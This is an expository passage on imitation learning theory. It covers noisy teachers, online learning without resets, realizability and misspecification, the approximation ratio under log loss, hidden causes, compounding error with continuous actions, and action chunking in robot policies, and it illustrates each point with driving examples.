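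In the first task, a small transformer added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote down the running total after each one. The researchers replaced 20% of the teacher's digits with random ones, and once a running total was wrong, they made all later digits random, so only about 0.3% of the teacher's answers had every running total right. With a clean teacher, most methods learned the task, and behaviour cloning learned it fastest. With the noisy teacher, the NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing in over a million interactions.

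Standard on-policy distillation is also an online method, but it failed. It samples the student's tokens at random, so a student that has picked up the teacher's noise soon writes a wrong total, after which the teacher's feedback is useless. The NAIL variants always let the student write its most probable token, which keeps the running total correct for longer and gives the student useful feedback on later steps. The experiment makes all digits random after a mistake, a deliberately pessimistic choice close to the worst case in the theory, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

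The second task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 270-million-parameter student and a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher noisy by raising its temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The teacher solved 59.9% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. All the online methods beat behaviour cloning when the teacher was at temperature 1. At temperature 4, only a NAIL variant that compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's achieved non-trivial accuracy.

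One likely reason a student can learn from a teacher that solves nothing is that a high temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities without changing their order, so they still show which token the teacher ranks highest even when its sampled text is nonsense. The student needs access to these probabilities, which a human expert can't provide. The smaller student may have been unable to represent the teacher's policy, so the noise theory alone doesn't explain the advantage of online methods with the better teacher.

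### One long run without resets

All these methods, including the online ones, assume that the task can be restarted. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out that this assumption suits a learner who gets a new car after every crash, but not a learner who has only one. They analyse a single endless run in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator resets. The demonstrator may be stochastic and respond to the whole history, so the proof needs no independent episodes.

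The learner starts with a prior weight on each policy in a list of possible demonstrator policies, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the leading policies. A policy is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading policy assigns to that action, and hands control to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

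For example, one leading policy might steer left with probability 60% and right with 40%, while another gives each direction 50%. The learner then steers left with probability 50% and right with 40%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 10% probability. As the leading policies come to agree, it asks less often.

This caution limits the damage the learner can do. If the true demonstrator is among the leading policies, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If it asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times what it would be under the demonstrator. If θ stays at or below 1% for 100 steps, any event in those steps is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control. A crash that the demonstrator would have once in 10,000 such runs would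 happen at most about 2.7 times in 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true demonstrator stays among the leading policies for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also bound the expected sum of θ³ over the endless run, so queries become rare, although they may never stop.

The bound on queries is far too loose to use for planning. In a simulated travel agency, a learner with about half a million candidate policies recommended restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps it queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 trials. With equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of θ³ for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The same huge constant appears in the general theorem that unlikely events stay unlikely, so that theorem is useful only for events that are extremely improbable under the demonstrator.

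Dropping episodes also requires the demonstrator to remain available indefinitely and the environment to respond in the same way whoever chooses the action. Someone has to set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it. The list of candidates must also contain the demonstrator's exact policy, an assumption they consider unrealistic in many applications.

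## Realizability, or whether the learner can represent the expert

Almost every bound so far has assumed realizability, meaning that the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. If the driver is deterministic, Π must contain a single policy that chooses the driver's action in every state the driver can reach. If the driver is stochastic, that policy must give each action the same probability as the driver does in each of those states.

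Realizability requires only that the policy class Π contain the driver's policy, so it can hold even if training never finds that policy. It also holds for a driver who makes random mistakes if Π contains a policy that makes the same mistakes with the same probabilities.

Misspecification, the failure of realizability, can occur because every policy in Π is too simple to reproduce the driver's rule. It can also occur because the driver uses information the learner never receives, in which case enlarging Π doesn't help.

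### Limited capacity

Suppose no policy in Π can take a hairpin bend correctly, and the driver is at a hairpin in one step out of 1,000. If the best policy in Π is right everywhere else, its imitation error is 0.1%. Call this smallest achievable error ε_apx. Under realizability, ε_apx is zero.

The classical analysis multiplies the imitation error by RH to bound the performance gap. With n recordings, training finds a policy whose error is ε_apx plus some estimation error, ε_est(n), so

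J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ RH · ε_apx + RH · ε_est(n).

More recordings shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With ε_apx = 0.1% and H = 1,000, the first term equals R, the whole reward range, so the bound guarantees nothing, however large n is.

Much of that loss can occur. If hairpins come at random and a wrong turn there takes the car off the road for good, the learner loses 368 of the 1,000 points on average. This matches the loss from the permanent slips earlier, but here it is the same whether the learner trained on a thousand drives or a million. A larger class might contain policies that can take hairpins, but the learner would need more recordings.

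### When training misses the best policy

Even if Π contains a policy that is nearly as good as the driver, training may not choose it. Suppose Π holds only two policies and each drive has 1,000 steps. The first policy is wrong at every step of foggy drives, which make up 2 drives in 1,000, so its imitation error is 0.2%. The second makes one mistake in every drive, so its imitation error is 0.1%. Counting disagreements therefore favours the second policy, even though it goes wrong in every drive, and more recordings would not change this.

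Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this problem using the Hellinger distance between whole runs. They ask how small a number C can be in the guarantee

(learner's distance from expert)² ≤ C · (best policy's distance from expert)² + (a term that vanishes as n grows).

C is called the approximation ratio. If C = 1, with enough data the learner gets as close to the expert as any policy in Π. For a deterministic expert, the performance gap is at most 4R times the left-hand side, so if C is constant, the performance lost to misspecification doesn't grow with the length of the run.

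For behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, C does grow with the length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it is of order H · log W, where W limits how many times more probable an action can be under the expert than under a policy in Π. They give an example with two policies to show that the growth is real. Here it is in driving terms, with H = 100 and W = 100:

- The fog policy always matches the driver except in fog, which affects 1 drive in 10,000. In fog it gives the driver's action a probability of only 1% at every step.
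- The roundabout policy always matches the driver except in drives that start at a roundabout, which make up 460 in 10,000. There it has a 20% chance of getting the first action wrong.

The fog policy departs from the driver in about 1 of every 10,000 drives, and the roundabout policy in about 92. But in 10,000 typical recordings, the one foggy drive adds 100 · log 100, or about 460, to the fog policy's loss. The 460 roundabout drives add log(1/0.8) each to the roundabout policy's loss, or about 103 in total. Training therefore selects the roundabout policy, and more data makes this more certain.

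A policy that gives zero probability to even one recorded action has an infinite loss, so training would select a policy that steers at random instead.

The horizon factor disappears if Π is close to the expert in χ² divergence, which is a stronger sense of closeness. This divergence is the expert's probability of a drive divided by the policy's probability, averaged over the expert's drives, minus one. Foster and colleagues show that the learner's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most of order log(|Π|/δ)/n plus the smallest χ² divergence of any policy in Π.

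This is a much stricter requirement, because the ratio is enormous whenever a policy gives a tiny probability to something the expert does. The fog policy almost always matches the driver, but its χ² divergence is about 10¹⁹⁶. The roundabout policy's is about 0.012, which makes it the best in the class by this measure, and training finds it. The bound has no factor of H, but it compares the learner with a policy that departs from the driver 92 times as often as necessary.

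### Avoiding the growth with the horizon

For the log-loss guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, C must also grow in proportion to 1/δ, because one rare drive in the recordings can outweigh hundreds of others. Rohatgi and colleagues remove this factor by training separate policies on different parts of the data and choosing among them with a more robust test. They can also replace log W with log(Hn) if the expert's probability for each recorded action is available, as it can be when a large language model is used to train a smaller one. Neither change removes the factor of H.

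They then show that no method can remove it if the method chooses its policy for each step without using the expert's later steps, even when given the expert's exact policy up to that point. When each step has separate parameters, this result covers every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses, and some online methods. For any method it covers, there is a problem where C is at least proportional to H.

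In the construction behind this lower bound, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−H). For a 100-step drive, that is about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying it by 100 has no practical effect. The authors acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The example with fog and roundabouts doesn't have this weakness, but it applies only to the logarithmic loss.

A method called the ρ-estimator, originally from statistics, achieves a constant C. It compares policies in pairs over whole drives. For each recorded drive, let x be the probability of the driver's actions under one policy divided by their probability under a rival. The drive adds

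(1 − √x) / (1 + √x)

to the policy's score against that rival, and a low score is good. The estimator returns the policy whose worst score against any rival is lowest.

Each drive's contribution lies between −1 and 1, so no single drive can dominate. In the example, the foggy drive adds one point to the fog policy's score against the roundabout policy. The 460 roundabout drives subtract about 0.056 points each, or 26 in total, so the estimator correctly chooses the fog policy.

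With a million policies, this requires about 10¹² comparisons, and each one uses every recorded step. For a neural network, comparing every pair is impossible, so the computer would instead have to search for the best policy and its strongest rival at the same time. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical compared with ordinary behaviour cloning.

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this problem entirely. They study a simple kind of sequence model that chooses each token using a weighted sum of fixed features. When the class contains the expert, gradient ascent on the log-likelihood learns these models efficiently. When it doesn't, they prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a C of the form e^((log H)^(1−c)) for a constant c > 0, which grows more slowly than every power of H.

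The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. The task is to identify a hidden set of bits from examples labelled by whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even, when some of the labels are wrong. The result doesn't cover learners that can see the expert's probabilities.

It also does not rule out values of C between a constant and H. For models with only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K tokens and reduces C to order H/K. Its running time grows steeply with K but is polynomial for any fixed K. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid the horizon factor, but extracting that information may take too much computation.

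### A traffic light that only the driver can see

In all these examples of limited capacity, the learner has the same information as the driver. Now suppose that the learner's camera points too low to see traffic lights. The driver brakes on red and continues on green, and each light is red half the time. The learner receives the same image in both cases, so it has to brake with the same probability, p, whatever the colour. Its chance of being wrong is

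½(1 − p) + ½p = ½.

This holds for every p, every policy class and every number of recordings.

If the lights are red 40% of the time, the choice of loss affects which mistakes the learner makes. Counting disagreements produces a policy that never brakes, which is wrong 40% of the time and runs every red light. The logarithmic loss produces a policy that brakes at random 40% of the time, which is wrong 48% of the time and runs 60% of red lights. Always braking is safest if running a red light is a disaster and stopping on green only wastes time, but neither loss selects it because it disagrees with the driver most often.

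A driver who obeys traffic lights that aren't recorded produces exactly the same recordings as one who tosses a coin at every junction. If Π contains the coin-tossing policy, realizability appears to hold, and the learner can match the recorded behaviour perfectly. The theorem for stochastic experts still doesn't guarantee a small performance gap, because the reward depends on the colour of the light, which isn't part of the recorded state.

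The learner can sometimes replace the missing information with other clues, such as whether the car in front is braking or what was visible a few seconds earlier. But adding history to the input can cause another problem.

### Copying the previous action

Suppose a driver in town chooses between waiting and going at each step, and repeats the previous action 95% of the time. A policy that always repeats the previous action will match 95% of the driver's recorded actions. But if the policy starts in a stationary car, its previous action was to wait, so it waits forever.

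This is consistent with the classical bound, because an imitation error of 5% over 100 steps gives a bound of 5R, which allows the learner to lose all the reward. Measuring error over whole drives reveals the problem, because the policy disagrees with the driver in every drive that includes a start or a stop.

If the traffic lights are hidden from the learner and nothing else predicts when the driver will start, the best available prediction is that the driver will repeat the previous action, and more data won't change that. A policy fitted with the logarithmic loss would have a 5% chance of switching at each step, so it would start after 20 steps on average, regardless of the colour of the light.

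If the lights are visible, a policy that responds to them can be right every time. But a learner with limited data may instead learn to repeat the previous action, because the two rules agree at most steps. Removing the previous action from the input can therefore improve the learner's driving even if it reduces accuracy on the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) discusses this kind of problem, and later work still cites it as showing that extra information can make a cloned policy worse.

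Online learning helps if the learner can see the light. While the learner's car is stopped, the driver tells it to go when the light turns green, and that answer becomes a training example. If the light is hidden from the learner, the driver gives different answers in situations that look identical to the learner, and asking more often doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Hidden causes and changed conditions

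Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive only a noisy measurement of something the expert responds to. In one of their examples, a driver judges tyre grip from how the car behaved a moment ago, while the recordings contain only indirect signs such as wheel slip. They also allow conditions to change between training and use, for example when a new car's sensor is calibrated differently.

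Cloning the driver from all the available measurements is sensible as long as conditions stay the same. If they change, the cloned policy can be systematically wrong, and more recordings don't correct it. Ignoring the measurements doesn't solve the problem either, because the recorded speed also contains information about grip.

For example, suppose the road is icy 60% of the time, and at high speed the driver brakes on ice and holds speed on a dry road. The driver seldom goes fast on ice, so only 10% of the recorded high-speed steps are icy. A learner that sees only the speed will learn to hold speed. But if the learner is as likely to reach high speed on ice as on a dry road, braking is the right action in 60% of its high-speed steps.

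Bo and Ghassami propose a different target for the learner, which is the action the expert would choose most often in each state if someone set the car to that state without regard to the hidden grip. In the example, this means braking at high speed. The target doesn't depend on how the sensor works, so a change in calibration doesn't affect it, but a change in how often roads are icy can.

They give conditions under which the recordings determine this target, using the noisy measurement and the previous state as separate clues about the grip. On partly simulated patient data, their method was more robust to changed conditions than behaviour cloning.

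A policy trained toward this target ignores the measurement when it acts, which discards useful information if the sensor is reliable and stays the same. The policy also can't reproduce decisions that depend on something it can't observe, so it would still be wrong half the time at the hidden traffic light.

Bo and Ghassami also list two 2025 methods, one by Zeng and colleagues and one by Shao and colleagues, for handling hidden causes that change over time. Both use instrumental variables, which are sources of variation that affect what the learner sees but are unrelated to the hidden cause. A random gust of wind that changes the car's speed could be one. All of these methods need extra assumptions about how the hidden cause operates, which recordings alone can't fully verify.

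### Language models with familiar and unfamiliar experts

Zhang and colleagues tested how much realizability matters for language models by using some experts that the student could represent and others that it could not. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on complete answers, with on-policy distillation, the standard online method.

To guarantee realizability, they used two copies of the same base model, one as the expert and one as the student. They trained the expert with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Because the two have the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights reproduces the expert exactly.

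The experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1. A student with 3 billion parameters was trained on 327,680 of these puzzles. The second task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also with a 3-billion-parameter student. The third used harder competition problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

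On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning matched the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with outside experts, and the student fell well short of its source's accuracy. The outside data for Countdown were ready-made correct solutions. For GSM8K, they came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems.

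GSM8K training with an outside expert also lowered the student's score on a general-knowledge test by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when the expert came from the same base model. On Countdown puzzles with larger numbers than those in training, students of the realizable expert again matched it, while students trained on the ready-made solutions did much worse.

These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of realizability. The expert from the student's own family had gone through only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning from the same starting weights, so the student needed only a small change to copy it. The outside experts differed in style as well as in ability. A student might fail to copy an outside expert because no setting of its weights would reproduce the expert's behaviour, or because training couldn't reach such a setting from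 the student's starting weights.

### Misspecification without compounding error

Zhang and colleagues argue that misspecification can hurt an offline learner even when H = 1. They treat a complete answer as a single action, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. Misspecification can still hurt because the expert may rarely demonstrate anything the learner can copy.

For example, suppose a delivery driver meets roadworks at one of 20 sites, each equally likely. In 99% of cases the driver reverses through a narrow gap, which no policy in Π can do. In the other 1%, the driver takes a detour. At each site only one of the left and right detours gets through, and the driver always picks it. The learner can only turn left or right, so Π contains 2²⁰ policies, one of which succeeds at every site.

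After 2,000 recordings, the learner has still seen no detour at about 37% of the sites. It has to guess at those sites, so it fails at about 18% of all sites. If the driver always took the detour, 20 recordings would leave about the same share of sites unseen.

The general lower bound on the performance gap is of order

min(1, C_cov · log|Π| / n),

where C_cov is the largest ratio between the best student's probability of an answer and the expert's. In this example C_cov is 100. Under realizability with an expert who earns full reward, it is 1, because the best student can be an exact copy of the expert.

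Asking the expert can help, but only if the learner asks how likely a specific action is. If it asks what the driver would do, as in DAgger, the answer is still "reverse" 99% of the time. If it can instead ask how likely the driver would be to turn left, the answer is either 1% or zero, and one question per site is enough to tell which. This again requires an expert that can report its own probabilities, such as a language model.

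Choosing actions that are likely under the expert helps a student only if those actions also tend to earn reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-coordinate action, where only the second coordinate affects the reward and any positive value earns a point. The expert's actions are centred on (−2, 2). A student whose first coordinate must be centred on 0, but whose second can be centred anywhere, ends up centred on (0, 2) after distillation and earns a point 97.7% of the time. A student whose two coordinates must have the same centre ends up centred on (0, 0) and earns a point only half the time, even though it can represent much better policies.

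They turn this idea into a condition under which online imitation works despite misspecification. The expert's score for an answer splits into a part proportional to the reward and a remainder that reflects other preferences, such as a liking for short answers. If the remainder can't make a low-reward student policy look nearly optimal, a student that does well on the expert's score also earns nearly as much reward as the best policy in its class.

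They also distilled two different 7-billion-parameter experts into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One expert raised the student's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions from 25.0% to 32.8%, while the other raised it only to 27.1%. Their estimate of the possible loss was smaller for the expert that helped the student more, as the theory predicts. But two experts are a small sample, and the estimate uses the students' actual rewards, so a team couldn't compute it from the expert's scores alone.

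### Distance from the expert and lost reward

Zhang and colleagues criticise using distances such as Hellinger and total variation under misspecification, because these count every difference from the expert as a possible loss of reward. They compared 840 answers to AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has nearly 700 billion parameters, with 840 from an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. The student's accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points lower, even though the distributions of answer lengths alone had a total variation distance of 30% and the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points.

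The total variation distance between complete answers is at least as large as the distance between their lengths. A bound based on the distance between complete answers therefore can't guarantee a gap below about 30 points here, which is more than five times the actual gap.

Rohatgi and colleagues have a good reason for using such distances. An imitation learner doesn't observe the reward, and when the state records the whole history, some reward function with a range of 1 makes the performance gap equal to the total variation distance, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions about the reward. They acknowledge that these distances may be too pessimistic when the reward has a known structure.

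The two papers therefore address different questions. In the roadworks example, the total variation distance from the driver is 99% for the perfect student policy and 100% for a policy that always takes the wrong detour. Because these distances are almost equal, the ρ-estimator could return either policy and still satisfy its guarantee. A small approximation ratio is valuable when some policy in Π is close to the expert. When none is, the guarantee implies little about reward, and a useful guarantee has to assume something about what the reward depends on.

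### Checking realizability from data

Recordings can sometimes rule out realizability. If the driver is deterministic and no policy in Π fits every recording, then Π doesn't contain the driver's policy. For a neural network, it is hard to establish that no policy fits, because training may have failed to find one that does.

In general, recordings can't confirm realizability. A large enough policy class can fit any finite set of recordings, whether or not it contains the driver's policy. A driver who obeys hidden lights also produces the same recordings as one who tosses a coin, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

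However, a team can test a particular learned policy without assuming realizability. Suppose it sets aside 299 drives before training, and a deterministic policy matches the driver at every step of all of them. If the policy departed from the driver in more than 1% of drives, the chance of this result would be below 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the performance gap is at most R/100 under the same conditions. This works even if the driver saw things that the recordings omit, because the same actions in the same circumstances produce the same drive.

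A policy that copies the previous action would fail this test at once, despite its 95% per-step accuracy. So would a policy whose inputs don't include the traffic lights. But the test is strict enough that a good policy may also fail it by making harmless choices that differ from the driver's.

Training on increasing amounts of data can help to show why a policy fails. For a deterministic driver in Π, the bound on the share of drives with a disagreement halves when the number of recordings doubles. If the measured share levels off, for example at 2%, possible causes include a policy class that is too small, missing information, a driver who acts at random and training that gets stuck. If a larger network lowers the plateau, capacity was probably part of the problem. If an extra camera lowers it, the learner was probably missing information.

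A team can also prevent much of the missing-information problem during recording by having the driver steer remotely using only the learner's camera feed. The learner then has access to everything the driver sees, so traffic lights hidden from the camera can't influence the recorded actions. The driver may perform worse under this restriction.

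## Discrete actions and the measure of error

The driver in the earlier examples chose among three actions, so a learner could match each choice exactly. A real steering wheel can turn to any angle. If the driver turns it by 4 degrees and the learner by 4.001, this is as large an error as steering off the road under a bound that only counts disagreements.

### Errors that more data cannot reduce

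The polynomial bounds depend either on the imitation error, which counts mismatched actions, or on the Hellinger distance between whole runs. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that neither is learnable for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Suppose a car's correct steering angle depends only on its position across the lane and changes gradually with that position. From n recorded positions, a learner can estimate the angle to within about 1/n. But it almost never gets the angle exactly right at a new position, so its expected rate of disagreement with the expert is 100% however large n is. The chance ρ of at least one disagreement in a run is then 1, and the bound Rρ does not rule out losing all the reward.

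The theorem for finite policy classes is still true. If the driver follows one of a million exact formulas, the formula can be identified from the recordings. Infinite classes are difficult because the proof counts representative policies instead. Two deterministic policies that always differ by a thousandth of a degree never produce the same action, so neither can represent the other.

A driver with slightly shaky hands is easier to copy by this measure. Suppose the driver's angle varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. A learner with the same variation and a target off by 0.001 degrees has a squared Hellinger distance of only 0.000025 from the driver at that step.

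For a deterministic driver, the usual alternative is squared error, which averages the squared difference between the two angles and does shrink with more data. However, a small squared error implies a small performance gap only if the reward changes gradually and small deviations do not grow too much later in the run. An abrupt change in reward is a problem because if a car earns a point inside the lane and nothing a millimetre outside it, a tiny error can lose the whole point.

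Simchowitz and colleagues relate action errors to the performance gap through a slope, L. Suppose that changing one action by one unit, with the learner in control afterwards, changes the expected cost of the rest of the run by at most L. The performance gap is then at most L times the total size of the learner's action errors, measured on the expert's states. When errors are counted as mismatches, the multiplier is at most H, but L can grow exponentially with H.

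### How small errors grow or fade

Suppose the learner's first action puts the car 0.001 metres to one side of where the driver would be, and the learner makes no further errors. If the distance grows by 10% a step, it reaches about 13.8 metres after 100 steps. If it shrinks by 10% a step, the distances at all the steps add up to less than 0.01 metres.

If the learner instead adds an error of 0.001 metres at every step, the distance reaches about 138 metres in the growing case and levels off just below 0.01 metres in the shrinking case.

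Better training helps little when errors grow. A single error of 0.001 metres grows past one metre after 73 steps, and an error ten times smaller does so after 97. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore delays this by only 24 steps.

### An exponential lower bound in stable systems

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error can grow exponentially even when the system is strongly stable, both on its own and under the expert's control.

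The expert is deterministic, and both its policy and the dynamics are smooth. The learner has n recorded runs, doesn't know the dynamics, and can't try actions in the system or query the expert. The system is exponentially stable, meaning the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, apart from a limited initial increase. This holds both in closed loop, where the expert reacts to the state, and in open loop, where the actions follow a fixed sequence.

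For some families of such problems, ordinary supervised learning reduces the error on the expert's states to order ε_n, which shrinks as a power of n. Yet for any learner that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has a performance gap of at least

C · min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

where C is a constant. Here L limits how sharply the learner's average action can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that rate of change can vary.

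For 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 131, not much more than the factor of H in the classical argument. For 200 steps, it is about 17,000. The second term in the minimum eventually caps this growth, and the cap is lower for policies that can react more sharply. A companion theorem shows that large errors occur with at least a constant probability, so the effect doesn't come only from a few disastrous runs.

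### Two cars with the same recordings

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. The numbers below come from Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, with its free parameter set to 0.2 and driving labels added.

Cars A and B each have an offset from the lane centre and a heading, and the driver can adjust both directly. In half the recordings, the car starts on the centre line with some heading. The driver cancels the heading's effect on the offset, so the car stays on the line. Both cars behave identically here, as do their drivers, so these recordings contain no information about which car is being driven or how to correct an offset.

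The other half of the recordings start elsewhere, and the first action has to follow a complicated curve. The driver lands exactly on the centre line, while the learner, which can only approximate the curve, lands slightly to one side.

If the learner's response to an offset is *a* times the offset, each step multiplies the offset by 1.2 + *a* in car A and by −0.95 + *a* in car B. When this multiplier is negative, the car crosses to the other side of the line.

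| Learner's response, *a* | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy car A's driver, −1.2 | 0 | −2.15 |
| Copy car B's driver, 0.95 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Ignore the offset, 0 | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| Best compromise, −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |

Each driver corrects an offset in one step in the matching car but more than doubles it at every step in the other. With the best compromise, the offset still grows by 7.5% per step in both cars, so an offset of one millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

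Without any steering, both cars would return to the centre line. In car A, an offset turns the heading back towards the centre, and the heading then moves the car back. But a learner that copies the recorded corrections cancels the heading's effect on the offset, which removes this natural recovery without having learned what should replace it. Not copying those corrections would avoid the problem but cause larger errors on the recorded states.

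### Which learners the bound covers

The bound restricts the policy that the learner returns, however the learner finds it, so it covers behaviour cloning, IRL without further interaction, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward. A simple policy depends only on the current state, and its average action changes smoothly with that state. Its actions may be random, but the randomness must be the same in every state, such as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.

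A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can avoid it in this construction by breaking one of the restrictions, for example by using a policy that depends on time as well as state. Such a policy can alternate between the two drivers' responses. The first response removes the offset in car A. In car B, it multiplies the offset by −2.15, and the second response then removes it.

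Choosing one of the two responses at random at each step also works most of the time. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has an offset, but in that run a one-millimetre offset has grown to about 2.1 metres. For a broader class of smooth random policies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound, under which the error either grows exponentially with H or falls more slowly with n than the error on the expert's states does.

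They also tested several methods on a system built from this construction. Cloning with squared loss did badly, and its errors when acting grew during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. Executing four or eight actions in a row without looking at the state did better still and avoided exponential growth. However, random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because this system recovers if the learner doesn't interfere. The experiment shows that more complex policies can avoid this failure, but not how often it would arise in practical tasks.

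### Unstable systems and more varied demonstrations

If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, no change to the policy is enough in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems where every offline learner, even one that remembers the whole run, has a gap of at least order 2^H · ε_n until the gap reaches a constant. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps. The construction needs many state variables (at least 43 for a 100-step run), and a learner can avoid exponential growth in some unstable systems with a single variable.

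The problem can be easier if random variation shifts the expert's state slightly in every direction, because the recordings then show how the expert responds to small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the gap for ordinary behaviour cloning then grows at most linearly with H for a given error on the expert's states, provided that error is small enough. The result requires smooth deterministic policies and an expert who keeps the system stable, but the system needn't be stable on its own. In the example, gusts of wind that pushed the recorded car off the centre line would reveal whether it was car A or car B.

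A team can also create this variation deliberately, as DART does. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses a simpler version, which adds noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions but records the intended ones. The paper proves that this avoids exponential compounding of errors even in unstable systems, if the expert can recover from small disturbances. The method keeps some recordings free of noise, because noisy runs can drift away from the expert's usual path. The result is consistent with the lower bound for unstable systems, which applies only to recordings of the expert acting without added noise.

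### Guarantees that assume stability

A different approach is to require the learner's policy to keep the system stable. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, assume that the dynamics are known, that the expert belongs to the policy class, and that the learner considers only policies that meet a stability condition. They bound the total difference between the learner's actions and the expert's in the states that the learner reaches. To reduce this total to ε, it is enough to have a number of demonstrations of order

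q · H^(2a(1 − 1/a²)) / ε^(2a),

where q is the effective number of parameters in the policy. The exponent a measures how slowly nearby runs converge. If their distance shrinks exponentially, a = 1 and the requirement is q/ε², with no dependence on H. If a = 1.1, a run ten times as long needs about 2.4 times as many demonstrations. If a = 2, it needs 1,000 times as many.

In experiments on a simple adjustable system and a simulated four-legged robot, Tu and colleagues found that the amount of data needed changed with stability as the theory predicted. But the guarantee relies on knowing the dynamics. In the example with two cars, someone would have to tell the learner which car it was driving.

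Rounding the actions makes exact matching possible again. Many robot models divide each control into bins so they can predict actions the way a language model predicts words. With 256 bins over a range of 60 degrees, each bin is about 0.23 degrees wide, and executing its midpoint changes the driver's angle by at most 0.12 degrees. The logarithmic-loss guarantees apply to the choice of bin, but more recordings don't reduce the rounding error, which can still compound.

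*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable around the expert's runs and a small change in state changes the bin probabilities only slightly. A deterministic driver fails the strict version of the second condition at the boundaries between bins, where a tiny movement of the car shifts all the probability from one bin to the next. Cao and Xie therefore also use a looser version, which ignores sufficiently small differences between actions. They show that ordinary smoothness isn't enough by itself, because errors can still compound exponentially when a deterministic policy is smooth.

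### Why action chunking works

Almost all large robot models now use action chunking, which means executing several actions in a row. A common explanation is that it reduces compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* proves that it can do so when the system is stable in open loop. With long enough chunks, the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's is at most a constant, independent of H, times the squared error on the expert's states.

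The reason is that the learner can't react badly to its own deviation in the middle of a chunk, so the deviation has time to fade. Suppose each new decision triples a deviation, which then shrinks by 10% a step until the next decision. After 10 steps it is still slightly larger than before the decision, but after 11 it is smaller. Even if each decision multiplied the deviation by 30, chunks of 33 steps would be long enough to shrink it below its original size. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action doesn't give this benefit.

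Many robots meet the stability condition because a low-level controller moves the arm to the position the policy outputs. In the paper's simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame, policies trained on 100 demonstrations succeeded much more often when they executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Missing information couldn't easily explain the improvement, because the policies had access to the full state.

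Experiments from 2026 suggest that reducing compounding error is often not the main reason it helps to execute actions in chunks, without new observations in between. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* compared experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe with experts who also relied on memory. The policies received two camera frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between one and 15 of them before the next observation. With human demonstrations, executing an intermediate number of actions worked best on all four simulated tasks. With scripted experts that didn't use memory, executing one action at a time worked best. Longer chunks became useful again when pauses and hidden plans were added to one of the scripted experts.

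Memory matters during a pause. A policy that sees only two frames of a motionless robot can't tell how long the robot has been waiting, so it may keep waiting forever, like the earlier policy that copied its previous action. Predicting a chunk of actions that includes the end of the pause gets the robot moving. Here chunking makes up for missing information, so the problem it solves is a failure of realizability rather than compounding error.

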